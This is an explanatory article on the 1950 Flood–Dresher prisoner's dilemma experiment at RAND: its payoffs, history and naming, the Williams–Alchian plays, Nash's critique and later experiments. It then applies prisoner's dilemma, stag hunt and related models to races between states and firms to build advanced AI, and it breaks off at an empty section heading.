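# The 1950 Flood–Dresher experiment and the prisoner's dilemma as a model of AI races

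## The game, its origin at RAND and its name

The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players in which each does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both act selfishly than if neither does. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher were mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in Santa Monica, California, that worked on military problems. In January 1950 they had two colleagues play the game, which did not yet have its name, a hundred times. Economists, biologists, political scientists and philosophers have since used it to model many situations in which people find it hard to cooperate, and writers on artificial intelligence now often apply it to the competition between AI companies and between states.

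### How the game works

In game theory, a game is any situation in which what each party gets depends on the others' choices as well as its own. The prisoner's dilemma has two players, here called Row and Column, who each choose either to cooperate or to defect. Neither knows the other's choice when choosing, and they cannot make a binding agreement beforehand.

Game theorists use a letter for a player's payoff in each of the four possible outcomes. T (temptation) is the payoff for defecting alone, R (reward) the payoff for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) the payoff for mutual defection, and S (sucker) the payoff for cooperating alone. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when each player ranks them T > R > P > S. In the table, Row's payoff comes first in each pair. The mathematician Albert Tucker chose these numbers in May 1950 for the story about prisoners. *Does the Prisoner's Dilemma Refute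 the Coase Theorem?* (Guerra-Pujol and Martínez-García, 2014) quotes Tucker's handout.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | R, R (0, 0) | S, T (−2, 1) |
| Row defects | T, S (1, −2) | P, P (−1, −1) |

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, last revised October 2025), Steven Kuhn explains in two steps why this ranking leads to defection. If Column cooperates, Row gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so Row should defect. If Column defects, Row gets −2 for cooperating and −1 for defecting, so Row should again defect. Row does not need to guess what Column will do or know what Column wants. A move that is best for a player whatever the other does is called a dominant strategy. The table looks the same from Column's side, so defection is dominant for both players.

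If both players follow the argument, each gets −1, though each would have got 0 if both had cooperated. With Tucker's payoffs, a player who switches from cooperating to defecting always gains 1 and lowers the other player's payoff by 2. When both switch, each gains 1 from their own switch and loses 2 from the other's, and so ends up 1 worse off.

Only the order of the payoffs matters for this argument. In their textbook *Games and Decisions* (1957), Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa used prison terms instead, which Amadae reproduces in *Prisoners of Reason* (2015): three months for a prisoner who confesses alone, one year each if neither confesses, eight years each if both do, and ten years for a prisoner who stays silent while the other confesses. One player may have far more to lose than the other, and the dilemma remains as long as each ranks their own four outcomes in the same order. When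 the same players meet repeatedly, theorists often also require R to be at least the average of T and S, so that the two cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other.

John Nash, a graduate student at Princeton in 1950, gave a more general definition of a stable outcome in a game. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing alone. Mutual defection is an equilibrium because a player who switches to cooperation alone drops from −1 to −2. Mutual cooperation is not, because either player can move from 0 to 1 by defecting. The two outcomes in which only one player defects are not equilibria either, since the cooperator can move from −2 to −1 by defecting. So the game has exactly one equilibrium, and both players would prefer mutual cooperation to it. This is possible because the definition covers only changes made by one player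 alone, not changes the two could make together.

### Two neighbouring games

All this assumes that the payoffs already include everything the players care about. Amadae doubts that they can, and lists several ways a prisoner might reason. One stays silent out of duty, another thinks of the pair as a team, and a third expects the partner to reason identically and so make the same choice. Game theorists widely reject this third argument, since one prisoner's choice does not cause the other's. In Amadae's view, the theory values only outcomes and so leaves no room for promises or principles as motives. The usual reply is that payoffs need not be selfish, and that a prisoner who hates to betray a partner has different payoffs. That reply preserves the logic, but it means that nobody can tell that a real situation is a prisoner's dilemma without first finding out what the people in it want.

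Another of Amadae's prisoners would stay silent if sure that the partner would too, and confesses only out of fear of being left alone with the long sentence. Such a player prefers mutual cooperation to defecting alone. If both players rank R above T and nothing else changes, the game becomes a stag hunt, ranked R > T > P > S. The name comes from a story of two hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Some writers call the stag hunt an assurance game.

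| Stag hunt | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 1, 1 | −2, 0 |
| Row defects | 0, −2 | −1, −1 |

Defection is no longer dominant. Row does best by cooperating if Column cooperates and defecting if Column defects, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both Nash equilibria. Which one the players reach depends on what they expect of each other. With these payoffs, Row gets the highest average payoff by cooperating if the chance that Column will cooperate is greater than one half. Trustworthy reassurance can therefore solve a stag hunt, but it achieves nothing by itself in a prisoner's dilemma, because a player who is certain that the other will cooperate still gains by defecting.

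Swapping R and P in the original ranking, instead of T and R, produces a deadlock: T > P > R > S.

| Deadlock | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | −1, −1 | −2, 1 |
| Row defects | 1, −2 | 0, 0 |

Defection is again dominant and mutual defection the only equilibrium, but now both players prefer it to mutual cooperation, so there is no dilemma for an agreement to resolve. Guerra-Pujol (2013) counts 78 possible two-player games in *The Parable of the Prisoners*, including these three. An onlooker who sees both sides defect cannot tell from that alone which of the three they are playing, though the remedy differs in each case.

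### Why RAND wanted a test

After the Second World War, RAND recruited mathematicians and other academics to study military strategy scientifically. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, RAND pursued game theory because of its possible applications to global nuclear strategy. John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern had published the founding book of game theory only in 1944, and the theory's best results concerned two-person zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. The players in such a game never both prefer one outcome to another, so it cannot be a prisoner's dilemma. Nuclear war is not zero-sum, because both sides can lose disastrously. According to Amadae, nuclear security was the first concrete problem for which game theorists found the prisoner's dilemma apt, and by the end of the 1960s they were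 using it to analyse arms control.

Flood had known for years that game theory was different from playing games. In a 1984 interview with Tucker, in Princeton University's *The Princeton Mathematics Community in the 1930s* (1985), Flood recalled first learning of the subject from a von Neumann lecture to undergraduates. About a year later Flood lectured on it too, and a colleague, without asking him, advertised the talk as "How to win at games of chance". A hundred students came, and fifty were left at the end. Flood said they had expected help with their poker, which the theory did not give them.

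Nash's equilibrium was a candidate for the "solution" of games that are not zero-sum. At RAND, Flood and Dresher thought they had a counterexample, a game with a single equilibrium that both players had good reason to dislike. No proof could show whether people would learn to settle on it anyway, so Flood and Dresher persuaded two colleagues to play. The game was one of several such trials. In *Some Experimental Games*, Flood (1958) reported six experiments and analyses on how well the theory applied to people playing or bargaining. They included everyday problems such as the sale of a used car and the division of five parcels among five people who valued them differently.

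### Raiffa and Nash

Howard Raiffa, who later co-wrote the 1957 textbook, found the same game independently at the University of Michigan. In *The Early Statistical Years*, an interview (Fienberg, 2008), Raiffa described working ten hours a week as a research assistant on a project for the Office of Naval Research. Submarine warfare was much discussed at the time, which led Raiffa to the work of von Neumann and Morgenstern, and then to survey the games that two players with two moves each can face. One stood out because in it "two wise players do worse than two dumb players".

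In a report for the Navy, dated to 1950 in the interview, Raiffa analyzed the game as played a fixed number of times, say twenty. Raiffa assigned probabilities to the ways other people might really play, rather than assuming they would follow the equilibrium, and worked out the best response. In informal experiments that Raiffa also ran, neither "tutored" nor "untutored" subjects behaved as the theory of the repeated game would predict, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. That finding seems to have been left out of the more accessible versions of the report. Raiffa has been careful not to claim to have discovered that dominant strategies can leave everyone worse off, remarking that economists had probably known this for a long time.

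Nash's 1950 dissertation also includes a game of this form. It is the second of six examples, and Nash uses it to illustrate technical ideas without giving it particular emphasis. The payoff table alone was evidently not enough to make anyone notice a paradox. Flood, Dresher and Raiffa noticed it because they were asking how people would play.

### Tucker's story

The story of the prisoners came from Albert Tucker, a Princeton mathematician and Nash's supervisor, who spent the academic year 1949–50 on leave at Stanford. In a March 1977 recording from the same Princeton University collection, Tucker attributed the story to the chance location of his office, in the basement of Stanford's psychology building. An encounter there with the department's chairman, Ernest Hilgard, led to Tucker giving an elementary talk on game theory to psychology students. He presented some zero-sum examples but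 did not want to suggest that the theory covered only such games. He therefore needed a non-zero-sum game as well, and he made up a story to give it "some psychological color".

Guerra-Pujol and Martínez-García quote the one-page handout for the talk, which Tucker gave in May 1950. In it, the police hold two men separately on a joint charge. If one confesses and the other does not, the first receives a reward of one unit and the second pays a fine of two. If both confess, each pays a fine of one. If neither confesses, both go free. With confession as defection and silence as cooperation, these payoffs match the first table above. Most later versions replace the fines with milder and harsher prison sentences.

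It is not certain where Tucker found the payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes him as trying to make Flood and Dresher's game accessible to the psychologists, but also cites Martin Peterson's suggestion that the talk was about Nash's work. In his own account, Tucker mentions neither source and says only that he devised an example. He could have drawn on either, since he was supervising Nash, had been Flood's deputy on a wartime research project, and during that same year at Stanford spent four or five weeks at RAND in a workshop Flood had organised on the routing of Navy tankers.

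### Who named it

Tucker's handout was titled "A Two-Person Dilemma" and does not contain the words "prisoner's dilemma", though the usual account credits him with the name as well. Hofstadter (1983), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*, wrote that Tucker published the first article on the game and named it there. However, Rasmusen (2005), who obtained details of the talk from Tucker in the 1980s while writing a textbook, lists the handout as unpublished notes.

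Guerra-Pujol and Martínez-García trace the first published account to Luce and Raiffa's 1957 textbook. Kuhn has since corrected the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, which used to credit Tucker with the title and now gives 1957 as the earliest known use of the label in print. Kuhn plausibly explains the mistake by noting that a journal reprinted the handout in 1983 under the longer title "A Two-Person Dilemma: The Prisoner's Dilemma", and readers assumed that Tucker had written the added words in 1950.

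The correction settles what was on the page, but it does not show that Luce and Raiffa coined the phrase. They introduced the story as one "known as the prisoner's dilemma" and called it popular, so the name must have been in use before they printed it. In the 1984 interview from the Princeton University collection, Flood asked Tucker what would have happened "if you hadn't given the name Prisoner's Dilemma". Tucker did not correct him and mentioned inquiries from the *Oxford English Dictionary*. A friendly remark made thirty-four years later is weak evidence, but it comes from one of the game's two inventors and fits the possibility that Tucker used the name in conversation, perhaps even in the talk, without writing it down. By 1960 the name had appeared in RAND's own publications. Lave's *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (1960) compared the experiments that had followed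 Flood and Dresher's.

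## What Williams and Alchian did in a hundred plays

Alchian was an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Williams a mathematician at RAND. Both knew the basics of game theory. They played the same game against each other a hundred times for pennies, could communicate only through their moves, and knew that the hundredth play would be the last. Each kept a log of comments on the plays. Flood reported the session in a RAND memorandum in 1952 and again in the 1958 article.

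### The payoffs

Unlike Tucker's two prisoners, Flood and Dresher's players faced unequal payoffs, which Roth (1993) reproduces in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*. The table lists them in cents, with Alchian's first.

| Flood and Dresher's game | Williams cooperates | Williams defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alchian cooperates | 0.5, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Alchian defects | 1, −1 | 0, 0.5 |

Alchian's payoffs for T, R, P and S are 1, 0.5, 0 and −1, and Williams's are 2, 1, 0.5 and −1. Both sets decrease in that order, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma for each player. Flood and Dresher numbered the moves 1 and 2, so the players had no words like "cooperate" to guide them.

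The payoffs favored Williams. He earned at least half a cent by defecting, whatever Alchian did, while Alchian could be sure only of breaking even. Mutual cooperation also paid Williams twice as much as Alchian. But each player earned half a cent more per play from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection. A player could therefore call mutual cooperation fair or unfair, depending on whether he compared the gains over mutual defection or the total payoffs.

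### How the play went

Before the first play, Alchian noted that Williams could win for certain by defecting, so he expected Williams to defect. Williams hoped that Alchian was bright. CooperToons' *John Nash*, a page on a caricaturist's website, follows the opening move by move. On the first two plays, Williams cooperated and Alchian defected. "What is he doing?!!" Alchian wrote. Williams decided that Alchian was not bright but might "wise up", and switched to defecting. Both defected on plays 3 and 4. On play 5 Alchian tried cooperating, but Williams defected again. Alchian lost a cent and commented, "Perverse!" After five plays, each player had earned one cent.

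After about ten plays, both players began to cooperate, according to Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*. But Alchian was unhappy at earning less than Williams and kept defecting at intervals, and Williams retaliated by defecting on the next play. In his log, Williams called Alchian a "stinker", a "shady character" and a "knave", and complained, "He can't stand success." Yudkowsky (2009), in *Fairness vs. Goodness*, quotes another of Williams's entries, "I'll teach him the hard way", and one of Alchian's, "He won't share."

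Alchian's complaint had some basis in the payoffs. Four plays of mutual cooperation put Williams two cents ahead, and one play in which Alchian alone defects closes the gap. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's essay would, in Alchian's place, have defected once after every four plays of mutual cooperation. If Williams had let those defections go unpunished, each player would have finished with 60 cents, more than the 50 cents Alchian would have earned from constant mutual cooperation or Williams from constant mutual defection.

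Yudkowsky sides with Williams, because mutual cooperation produces the largest total, 1.5 cents a play against at most 1 cent for any other outcome. In Yudkowsky's view, the ideal solution would be for Williams to bribe Alchian, but the rules gave them no way to do that or even discuss it. Alchian could ask for a larger share only by defecting, and Williams could not tell from the move alone whether Alchian wanted a fairer split or was just being greedy.

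Williams's punishment was also a weak deterrent, because a single play of it cost Alchian nothing if he saw it coming. Two plays of mutual cooperation earned Alchian one cent and Williams two. If Alchian defected once and then cooperated while Williams retaliated, Alchian made nothing over the two plays and Williams made one cent. But if Alchian expected the retaliation and defected again, he still made one cent, and Williams lost half a cent.

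The quarrel eventually died down, and both players cooperated on every play from 83 to 98. In their logs from this stretch, they worried about the end of the game. Each saw that defection made sense on play 100, when the other could no longer retaliate. Alchian wanted to start defecting before Williams did, and he defected on play 99. In the Stanford University account, both players defected on play 100, but according to another comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Williams cooperated through the last play.

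### What they earned

Over the hundred plays Alchian cooperated 68 times and Williams 78 times. These counts nearly determine the earnings. If both cooperated in n plays, Alchian cooperated alone in 68 − n, Williams cooperated alone in 78 − n, and both defected in the remaining n − 46. Multiplying by the payoffs gives:

- Alchian: 0.5n − (68 − n) + (78 − n) = 0.5n + 10 cents
- Williams: n + 2(68 − n) − (78 − n) + 0.5(n − 46) = 0.5n + 35 cents

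Roth gives the earnings as 40 cents for Alchian and 65 for Williams, and both figures imply that the players cooperated together in 60 plays. CooperToons also reports 60 plays of mutual cooperation and 14 of mutual defection, but its figure of 45 cents for Alchian must be a slip.

| Outcome | Plays | Alchian's cents | Williams's cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Alchian alone defected | 18 | 18 | −18 |
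| Williams alone defected | 8 | −8 | 16 |
| Both defected | 14 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 65 |

Constant defection would have earned Alchian nothing and Williams 50 cents, while constant cooperation would have earned Alchian 50 cents and Williams 100. Alchian's defections therefore halved the gap between the two players, from 50 cents to 25. Alchian finished only 10 cents below what he would have earned from constant cooperation, and Williams finished 35 cents below. Although Alchian had the worse payoffs, he gained more from the cooperation, earning 40 cents more than he would have from constant defection, compared with 15 cents more for Williams.

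Flood and Dresher took the result as evidence against the hypothesis that people tend to choose Nash equilibrium strategies. Flood suggested that people who play the same game repeatedly start near an equilibrium and then look for something better, which describes Alchian and Williams well. Flood and Dresher also thought that "splitting the difference" would explain such games better than equilibrium does. This session gives that idea little support. The players' earnings matched neither an even split of the gains over constant defection, which would have given them 50 and 100 cents, nor an even split of the total, which would have given them equal amounts.

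### Reasoning back from the last play

Defection is each player's dominant strategy in a single play, but not over a hundred plays, because a move can affect what the other player does later. Suppose Williams cooperates until Alchian defects and then defects for good, a strategy game theorists now call grim trigger. If Alchian always defects, he earns one cent on the first play and nothing afterwards. If he cooperates for 99 plays and defects on the last, he earns 50.5 cents.

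Even so, game theory predicts defection on all hundred plays. The argument, backward induction, starts from the end:

1. On play 100 there is no future to protect, so each player does better by defecting whatever the other does.
2. On play 99 both players can foresee this. Nothing they do now will change play 100, so neither has a reason to hold back, and both defect.
3. Play 98 is now effectively the last play that matters, and the same reasoning applies to it, then to play 97, and so on back to the first.

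As Roth notes, both players defect on every play in any equilibrium of the hundred-play game. The argument works backward from play 100, and the case for defecting on each earlier play relies on the players' confidence that both will defect on all the later ones. Alchian followed this argument only as far back as play 99. He defected on that play, which is the best reply for a player who expects the other to defect on play 100, but only after sixteen plays of mutual cooperation that the full argument rules out.

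### Nash's reply

Flood and Dresher showed a draft to Nash, and Flood printed Nash's comments in the report. Nash objected that they had not run a hundred tests of the equilibrium. Because the players saw and reacted to each other's moves, they were playing "one large multimove game", in which a strategy is a complete plan that includes how to respond to whatever the other player has done.

Nash accepted that constant defection was still the only exact equilibrium of this large game, but he pointed out that the players would be very close to an equilibrium if both adopted grim trigger. They would then cooperate throughout, and Alchian would earn 50 cents and Williams 100. By departing from grim trigger, Alchian could gain at most half a cent and Williams at most one cent, in each case by defecting on the last play. Each gain is 1% of that player's total.

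Nash also doubted that anyone could reason back through a hundred plays, and compared the task to the hangman's paradox. In that puzzle, a judge tells a prisoner that he will be hanged one day next week, on a day he does not expect. The prisoner rules out the last day, because by then he would expect it, then the day before it, and so on until no day is left. He is then hanged on Wednesday, which he did not expect. Nash expected real players to behave roughly as if the game had no fixed end, with occasional defections to test the opponent and "a little flurry of aggressiveness at the end". According to their two logs, Williams and Alchian played close to this way.

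In a game whose end really is uncertain, Nash noted, grim trigger is an exact equilibrium. There is then no last play from which to reason back. Suppose that after each play the game continues with probability q. Against grim trigger, a player who defects gains T − R at once and afterwards gets P instead of R on every play. Cooperation is the better choice as long as

q ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With Flood and Dresher's payoffs, the threshold is 1/2 for Alchian and 2/3 for Williams. A continuation chance of 2/3 means an average of only three plays, so cooperation can be in both players' interest even when the game is likely to be short. But an uncertain end does not guarantee cooperation, because constant defection is still an equilibrium. By the folk theorem, many mixtures of cooperation and defection are also equilibria when players are patient enough.

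Flood and Dresher thanked Nash for his comments but kept their own interpretation. Nash was right that the hundred plays were not independent tests, but the equilibrium still failed as a prediction. Constant defection was also the only exact equilibrium of the long game, and the players defected together in just 14 plays. Nash's argument does show that players who come within about a cent of an exact equilibrium can do the opposite of what it requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the philosopher Brian Skyrms's observation that Nash's few sentences anticipate several later developments in game theory, including the study of approximate equilibria and of the limits on human reasoning.

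Nash was surprised by how little the two players had cooperated, and remarked, "One would have thought them more rational." This is hard to reconcile with a story by the economist Barkley Rosser, reprinted by Econlib (2013), in which Nash was so upset at the players for not defecting every time that he gave up game theory. In fact, Nash went on to publish a paper on experimental games with three colleagues in 1954.

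### What one pair can show

A single pair can refute the claim that capable people always settle on the equilibrium, but it can't show how often they fail to, or why. Alchian and Williams were colleagues who had to go on working together, and neither could win or lose more than two cents on a play. Soon afterwards Alvin Scodel, Sayer Minas and colleagues ran follow-up experiments, also for money. According to Roth, some of what they saw made them doubt that very small payments differ much from imaginary ones.

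The players' aims are a further difficulty, because Alchian's log shows that he was concerned with the difference between the two totals, which the payoff table leaves out. In a 1954 paper, Nash and his colleagues advised experimenters to use unsymmetrical games, so that players would have no obviously fair division to agree on. Flood and Dresher's game was unsymmetrical, but Alchian pursued equal shares anyway. Nash and his colleagues also recommended changing partners between plays, as Nash had already suggested to Flood and Dresher. Nash thought the results would be "quite different" if players rotated and learned nothing of the others' choices until the end.

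### Later experiments

Experiments over the following decade gave conflicting results. Luce and Raiffa had conjectured that reasonable people would cooperate if they played the game repeatedly, but the experiments Lave reviewed in 1960 had found little cooperation. Lave presented other results that showed more cooperation, and attributed most of the difference to technique, since economists and psychologists had designed their experiments with different interests in mind.

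*A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012) summarises much of the work since. In games of 300 or more plays with a fixed partner, Anatol Rapoport and colleagues found mutual cooperation in over 60% of plays when the payoffs favoured it most and in under 50% when they favoured it least. Alchian and Williams's 60% is therefore not unusual. In later experiments, people played a ten-play game several times, each time with a new partner, which gave them a chance to learn how such games end. Most still cooperated in the early plays, but cooperation began to break down around the fifth play and was rare after the eighth. Experience therefore taught people some backward induction, but far from all of it.

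Experiments with an uncertain end broadly support Nash, though an early one, from 1978, gave mixed results. In later ones, cooperation depended strongly on the chance of another play, and individual players cooperated as much as 85% of the time when that chance was 90%. Payoffs also mattered. In one set of experiments published in 2011, players cooperated about 35% of the time on average, but 76% under more favourable payoffs.

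In their own experiment, Friedman and Oprea varied how quickly players could respond. They paired students anonymously for 60-second periods, with a new partner each time, and paid them according to their points. In one version, students could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment, and each saw the other's current choice. In another, they learned the other's choice only when the period ended. In a third, the period was divided into eight equal steps, and students saw the choices after each one. Friedman and Oprea used four sets of payoffs, one of them close to Flood and Dresher's when put on the same scale.

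When students could respond continuously, the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90% in most cases. It was less than half that with eight steps and close to zero in single plays. The single plays resemble the test that Nash had proposed, and the result was as different as he had predicted. Friedman and Oprea changed the number of steps in further sessions. There was little mutual cooperation with two 30-second steps, but nearly as much with sixty one-second steps as in continuous time.

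Every period had a known end, so backward induction called for constant defection whether the period had two steps or sixty. To explain why the students cooperated anyway, Friedman and Oprea draw on a 1986 result by the economist Roy Radner. A player can use grim trigger but plan to defect on the last play regardless. If the other player, also using grim trigger, defects first, the loss is limited to about one play, because the reply comes on the next. With Flood and Dresher's payoffs, this plan leaves Alchian at most 1.5 cents, and Williams at most 2.5 cents, worse off than if they had known exactly when the other would defect. Defecting too early can cost far more. Alchian gives up 49.5 cents if he defects from the first play against a partner who would have cooperated to the end. A player therefore risks less by waiting when each step is a smaller part of the whole game.

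## When the payoffs of an AI race form a prisoner's dilemma

Flood and Dresher chose the payoffs of their game, but nobody can choose the payoffs of the competition to build advanced AI. Anyone who calls that competition a prisoner's dilemma is therefore making a claim about what each side stands to gain and lose.

An early formal model, *Racing to the Precipice* by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016), examined how far rival developers would cut back on safety. One of its results, recounted by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, was that rivals who know more about each other's progress may take greater risks. The 2016 model did not explain why the rivals had chosen to race. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) take up that question in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report that cites Flood's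 1952 memorandum.

### RAND's single-round model

Two states, such as the United States and China, compete to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects safety. Exactly one state develops AGI first and receives a payoff of A. The other, which can still adopt the technology later, receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. A state that stays at baseline while its rival accelerates wins with probability x, which is below 0.5. If either state accelerates, both lose c, the expected harm from misuse, loss of control or conflict between great powers.

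Staying at baseline is cooperation and accelerating is defection. The last two columns of the table use A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2.

| Payoff | Formula | c = 10 | c = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, accelerating alone | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 74 | 54 |
| R, both at baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | 60 | 60 |
| P, both accelerating | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 50 | 30 |
| S, at baseline alone | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 26 | 6 |

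R is greater than P whenever c is positive. Subtracting S from P leaves (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is also positive, since x is below 0.5 and the first state gains more than the second. This is the value of extra speed: the increase in a state's chance of winning, multiplied by the first-mover advantage. Subtracting R from T gives the same amount minus c. The race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if

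(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

and a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, if the inequality is reversed. In the example the value of speed is 0.3 × 80 = 24, so a cost of 10 produces a prisoner's dilemma and a cost of 30 a stag hunt. The total benefits of AGI do not affect the result, because adding the same amount to A and B leaves the difference unchanged.

In both cases, a state that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too. The rival's acceleration already imposes the harm c on both states, so holding back prevents no harm and lowers the state's own payoff by 24. Even in the stag hunt, a state does better by holding back only if the chance that its rival will also hold back is greater than (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c. With c = 30, that threshold is 24/30, or 80%. It falls to 50% when c reaches 48.

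Abraham and colleagues assume that both states agree on all these numbers. Suppose instead that one state puts c at 10 and the other at 30. The first will accelerate whatever the other does, and the second, if it knows this, will accelerate too. Mutual acceleration is then the only equilibrium, even though only one government doubts the danger.

They also assume that a second accelerating state adds nothing to the danger, and they say later work could change this. If c is 10 when one state accelerates but 40 when both do, P drops from 50 to 20, below the 26 that a state gets by holding back alone. Each state then does best by doing the opposite of its rival, which makes the game chicken instead of a prisoner's dilemma.

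### Whether racing serves a state's own interest

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start from the payoffs they think advocates of racing have in mind: 4 for racing alone, 3 if neither side races, 2 if both do, and 0 for holding back alone. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, but they argue that two of them are too high.

They lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 because of the risks. AI could escape human control, a group could use obedient AI to seize power, or a state could start a war to stop its rival from getting AGI first. Technical work on making AI do what its developers intend would not by itself remove the last two dangers, and laws and treaties take time. Racing also hampers the technical work. If it doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next replaces it.

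Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not be able to dominate anyone. Domination might require a lead of many generations, and a rival could steal the leading model, or sabotage or bomb the data centres where it runs. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with their revised payoffs, a state still never does worse by racing than by holding back. It gets 3 either way if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races.

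They reduce the payoffs to account for the risks only when both sides race, but their argument supports a larger change, because a state racing alone would run many of the same risks. Subtracting 1 from both sides' payoffs when only one races, as RAND's model does with c, gives 2 for racing alone and −1 for holding back alone. With 3 for mutual restraint and 1 for mutual racing, the game is a stag hunt.

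They also argue that a state which races makes its rival more likely to race. This is an objection to the model as well as to its payoffs, because neither state can influence the other in a single simultaneous choice. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, because they consider that certainty unrealistic. Writing in 2025, they did not think a race to AGI had begun.

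Roussel and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion with a different account of the danger. In their model, two states compete to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability in almost all economically relevant fields. Each state either races, with a 15% risk of disaster if it wins, or pauses to make its system safe. A pause only delays the race, so a state that pauses may still win. Only the winner's precautions affect the risk of disaster. A state that pauses while its rival races can therefore prevent a disaster by winning, whereas in RAND's model it loses c regardless.

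They measure the harm of disaster, C, against the value of winning safely, which they set at 1. Take two equally capable states, a loser that gets nothing, and the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty they plot. A state that races against a pausing rival wins about 82% of the time. Their formulas then give three ranges:

- If C is below about 1.6, racing is dominant and the game is a prisoner's dilemma.
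- If C is between 1.6 and about 8.9, it is a stag hunt.
- If C is above 8.9, a state does better by pausing even if its rival races.

So a state that considers disaster ten times as bad as winning is good should pause on its own. The 15% comes from surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary widely. At 5%, the threshold for a stable mutual pause rises only to about 2.9, partly because the model assumes that a state taking less risk also gains less speed.

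When one state is ahead, the two can have different incentives. Suppose that one has a lead that would give it an 88% chance of winning at equal speeds, and that C is 2. The leader does better by pausing whatever its rival does, but the laggard does better by racing because it may overtake a leader that pauses. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion". A state with good reason to pause therefore cannot assume that its rival has one too.

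### If the winner takes everything

Many advocates of racing accept that it is dangerous but think that losing would be worse. In a 2024 forecast that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, Leopold Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to bring "a decisive economic and military advantage" and wrote that the free world's survival would be at stake. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also holds that democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI.

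In RAND's terms, B could be far below zero. Abraham and colleagues assume that the second state still benefits, but the inequality doesn't require this. If coming second is worth −100 instead of 20, the value of speed rises from 24 to 60, and the example with c = 30 turns from a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. Raising c to 70 would make it a stag hunt again, but a state would still need to be 86% sure of its rival's restraint before restraint became its own better choice. This is the best case for racing because it implies that, even granting the danger, a government should accelerate unless it is nearly certain that its rival is holding back.

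It is weaker against an agreement to build no AGI at all. Let a mutual halt be worth 0, winning be worth V and disaster do harm D. Suppose that a state that breaks the agreement causes disaster with probability p and otherwise wins. Breaking the agreement then has a positive expected value only if p is less than V/(V + D). If disaster is 19 times as bad as winning is good, p must be below 5%. The harm of losing is not in the formula because neither state comes second if both keep the agreement. That harm is a reason to race against a state that is racing, but not to break an agreement that the other side is keeping. In RAND's model, by contrast, one side comes second even if both stay at baseline, so the fear of losing tempts states to accelerate in every case.

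The decisive prize also matters less if caution slows a side only slightly. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates that concrete safety demands would affect that race by perhaps 1–2%. If x were 0.48, the value of speed would be only 4 even with B at −100. But the estimate concerns modest rules, which may remove only a small part of the danger. A long pause by one side would remove more of the danger but slow that side far more, so x and c cannot be chosen separately.

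### Companies as players

RAND's model assumes that governments steer the companies. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield considered the companies themselves in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argued that AI developers are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other to do the same, gain more from mutual cooperation, lose less by cooperating when others defect, gain less by defecting when others cooperate, and lose more from mutual defection.

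Apart from trust, these conditions are a higher R, a higher S, a lower T and a lower P. Only raising R or lowering T can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and trust helps only after that. Companies under one government have an advantage over states because the law can change T. In the example with c = 10, T exceeds R by 14 and P exceeds S by 24, so a penalty of between 14 and 24 for accelerating would create a stag hunt, and a larger one would make restraint dominant.

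In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government to make them. Each firm can change its speed at any moment. Safety advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. When the leading firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profits rise as its own capability grows and fall, by less, as its rival's grows.

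When risk is low, the firms race. At intermediate risk, both racing and pacing are equilibria, much as in a stag hunt. At high risk, pacing is an equilibrium but permanent racing is not. Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for longer, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

The low-risk case need not be a prisoner's dilemma. Since both firms' profits grow when they advance together, they may prefer racing together to keeping pace with safety, which makes the game a deadlock. Suppose joint racing raises profits by 10% a year and safety advances at half the top speed. By Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, both firms then earn more from permanent racing than from keeping pace with safety if the annual risk of disaster is below 5%. They would accept a risk of 4% a year, which most people would find appalling, because they count only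 their own lost profits.

### What the calls for pacing reveal

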